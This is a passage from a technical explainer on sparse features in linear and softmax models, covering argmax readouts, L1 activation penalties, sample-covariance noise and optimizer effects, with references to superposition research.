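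Language models also choose from far more outputs than they have dimensions. Their last layer computes a linear score for every word or word fragment in the vocabulary, and softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice* (Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez, 2022) studies which outputs can ever get the highest score. Without a bias, an output can never score highest if its weight vector lies inside the region enclosed by the other outputs' vectors. With four outputs in two dimensions, for example, this happens to the fourth if its vector lies inside the triangle formed by the other three.

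"Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice" tested 7 language models and 143 translation models for outputs that cannot score highest for any hidden vector. Only 13 models had such outputs, all of them translation models, and the affected outputs were rare and noisy vocabulary entries. A low-dimensional linear layer can therefore let a very large number of outputs score highest. This is a weaker property than reconstruction, because each output only has to score highest for some hidden vector, not necessarily the one its own feature produces.

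Sparsity matters to this readout because active features must produce larger outputs than inactive ones. With 1,000 random directions in 100 dimensions, a single active feature with value 1 gives a correct output of 1, and the largest output for an inactive feature is typically about 0.3. With ten active features of that size, the largest inactive output is about 1, as large as a real signal.

Adding the readout after training doesn't change what a linear model learned from squared error. If the features are uncorrelated and have unequal values of $I_i v_i$, the dropped features have no direction, and no readout can recover them. If there are instead 1,000 equal, uncorrelated features, training typically ends in a random 100-dimensional subspace, where the diagonal entries of $M$ are around 0.1 and the off-diagonal ones around 0.01. The largest output then identifies almost any feature that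 is active alone, even though the squared error is no lower than if the model had dropped 900 features. A nonlinear readout can therefore recover much more from a linear model than its squared error suggests.

The readout can also be part of the loss, as in the standard way of training classifiers. *Cross-entropy* penalizes a low probability for the correct output $t$:

$$-x'_t + \log\sum_j e^{x'_j}.$$

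Roe and Goldstein mention softmax cross-entropy as part of the motivation for their own loss, because cross-entropy uses only the target's probability. But that probability depends on every output, so false activations raise the loss. They matter little if they stay well below the target's output, which makes cross-entropy more lenient than squared error but much stricter than a loss that ignores them. Because of the exponentials in the softmax, the expected loss also depends on moments of every order, so two feature distributions with the same covariance can have different best weights.

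### Penalties on activations and weights

A penalty on the size of the hidden activations can make sparsity matter even under squared error. The usual choice is the *L1 penalty*, which adds $\lambda\,\mathbb E\big[\sum_k |h_k|\big]$ to the loss. This term depends on the average absolute value of each hidden activation, which its variance doesn't determine. For features with variance 1, $\mathbb E|x|$ is about 0.80 if they are Gaussian, but 0.1 if they are $\pm10$ in 1% of inputs and 0 otherwise.

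Suppose a model has one Gaussian feature and one sparse feature, with the same variance and importance, but only one hidden dimension. The squared error is the same whichever feature it stores. The penalty adds $0.80\lambda$ for storing the Gaussian feature and $0.1\lambda$ for storing the sparse one, so a small penalty makes the model keep the sparse feature.

When both features are sparse, the penalty favours dropping one over storing both along a shared direction. The penalty is $0.1\lambda$ for storing one feature and $0.14\lambda$ for storing both along $W \approx [0.71, 0.71]$, while the squared error is the same. For these $\pm1/\sqrt p$ features, sharing a direction has the lower penalty only when $p$ is above about 0.59. For two Gaussian features, the penalty is the same either way.

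For sparsity to matter, the penalty cannot be on squared activations. The average of $h_k^2$ depends only on second moments, so for centred data such a penalty treats sparse and dense features alike.

In *ICA with Reconstruction Cost for Efficient Overcomplete Feature Learning*, Le, Karpenko and colleagues (2011) added a smooth version of the L1 penalty to the squared error of a tied linear autoencoder. They prove that for whitened data the reconstruction term reduces to a multiple of the squared distance between $W^\top W$ and the identity matrix. That distance does not depend on the data, so the method can learn about the shape of the distribution only through the penalty. *σ-PCA* explains that looking for sparse activations is one way to look for directions along which the data are not Gaussian.

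Le and colleagues mostly wanted more hidden units than inputs, not compression, and they used the reconstruction term to keep the weights from becoming zero or identical to each other. Their success shows that a linear encoder can respond to sparsity, but it is not evidence that a narrow linear model can store extra features.

Making the *weights* sparse does not make feature sparsity matter. Magdon-Ismail and Boutsidis minimize squared error while limiting each hidden unit to at most $r$ inputs. Like tying the weights, this only restricts which matrices are allowed, so the covariance argument still applies. They prove that for $m$ hidden units, an $r$ of order $m/\varepsilon$ is enough to bring the error within a factor of $1+\varepsilon$ of PCA's, with no condition on how often the inputs are zero.

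A sparse-weight constraint can still change $W^\top W$. If the features are equal and each hidden unit may read only one of them, the solution has to store $m$ features in orthogonal directions instead of using an arbitrary subspace. This happens whether the features are dense or sparse.

### Finite data and noisy gradients

With a fixed training set, the covariance argument holds exactly for the *sample covariance*, the covariance matrix computed from the training examples. But two samples from distributions with the same true covariance usually have different sample covariances, and sparse features make the difference larger.

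For a feature with mean zero and variance 1, the sample variance from $N$ examples is essentially the average of $x^2$. The variance of $x^2$ is $\mathbb E[x^4] - 1$, so the variance of the average is

$$\frac{\mu_4 - 1}{N}.$$

This is $2/N$ for a Gaussian feature and $99/N$ for the sparse one. With 1,000 examples, the standard errors are 0.045 and 0.31. The sparse feature is active in about ten of them, and seven or thirteen would not be unusual.

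This noise can lead the model to keep the wrong feature. Suppose that two equally important features compete for the last hidden dimension, with true variances of 1 and 0.9. The table shows roughly how often a sample ranks them in the wrong order:

| Examples | Gaussian features | Sparse features, $p = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5% | 40% |
| 10,000 | almost never | 23% |
| 100,000 | almost never | 1% |

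The mistake raises the true loss only from 0.9 to 1, but someone who looks at the weights would see a different set of features from the one the theory predicts.

The covariances between features behave differently. If two independent features have variance 1, their product $x_1x_2$ also has variance 1, whether or not they are sparse, so their sample covariance has a variance of about $1/N$. In the Gaussian data, the sample covariance is almost always slightly off zero, and with 1,000 examples this typically tilts the kept direction about 15° towards the competing feature. In about 90% of samples of that size, the sparse features never occur together, so their sample covariance is practically zero. Sampling noise therefore tends to make the directions of dense features overlap slightly. With sparse features, the directions stay at right angles, but the model may keep the wrong feature.

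Very small samples of sparse data can also produce misleadingly good results. With 20 toy features and $p = 0.001$, 100 inputs contain on average only about two of the features. Five hidden dimensions are then enough to reconstruct the training set perfectly, but the same model would fail on most of the features that had not appeared.

#### Noise during training

Training on small batches adds the same kind of noise to every step, because each step uses the second moments of the current batch instead of the true ones. While a feature is only partly stored, the noise in its gradient has variance proportional to $(\mu_4 - 1)/B$ for a batch of $B$ examples. The sparse feature therefore needs about 50 times as many examples as the Gaussian one for an equally precise step. It is absent from 37% of batches of 100 examples.

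Near the best solution, the remaining noise comes from products of a kept feature and a dropped one. These products have the same variance for sparse and dense features, but for sparse features the noise comes in rare, large values. At $p = 0.01$, a given product is zero in 9,999 of 10,000 examples and $\pm100$ in the other one.

This noise affects some optimizers. Adam, which Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim used, divides each step by a running estimate of the gradient's typical size. That estimate depends on squared gradients and hence on fourth moments, so Adam can take different paths on sparse and dense data even when the average gradients and the loss it minimizes are the same.

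This helps explain the condition "if optimized well enough" set by Elhage and colleagues. According to *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (Henighan, Carter and colleagues, 2023), that earlier work was limited to the infinite-data regime, so it had no fixed sample whose covariance could lead the model to the wrong solution. The condition then concerns slow training and noisy steps, which more steps and a smaller step size can overcome.

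Their linear experiment also lets us estimate how much data this takes. The fifth and sixth features have importances in the ratio 1 to 0.7, and the model should keep the fifth. Separating the two by three standard errors takes about 120 inputs at $p = 1$ but about 270,000 at $p = 0.001$. With a smaller fixed data set, even perfect optimization might keep the wrong feature, because it would find the best weights for the sample covariance.
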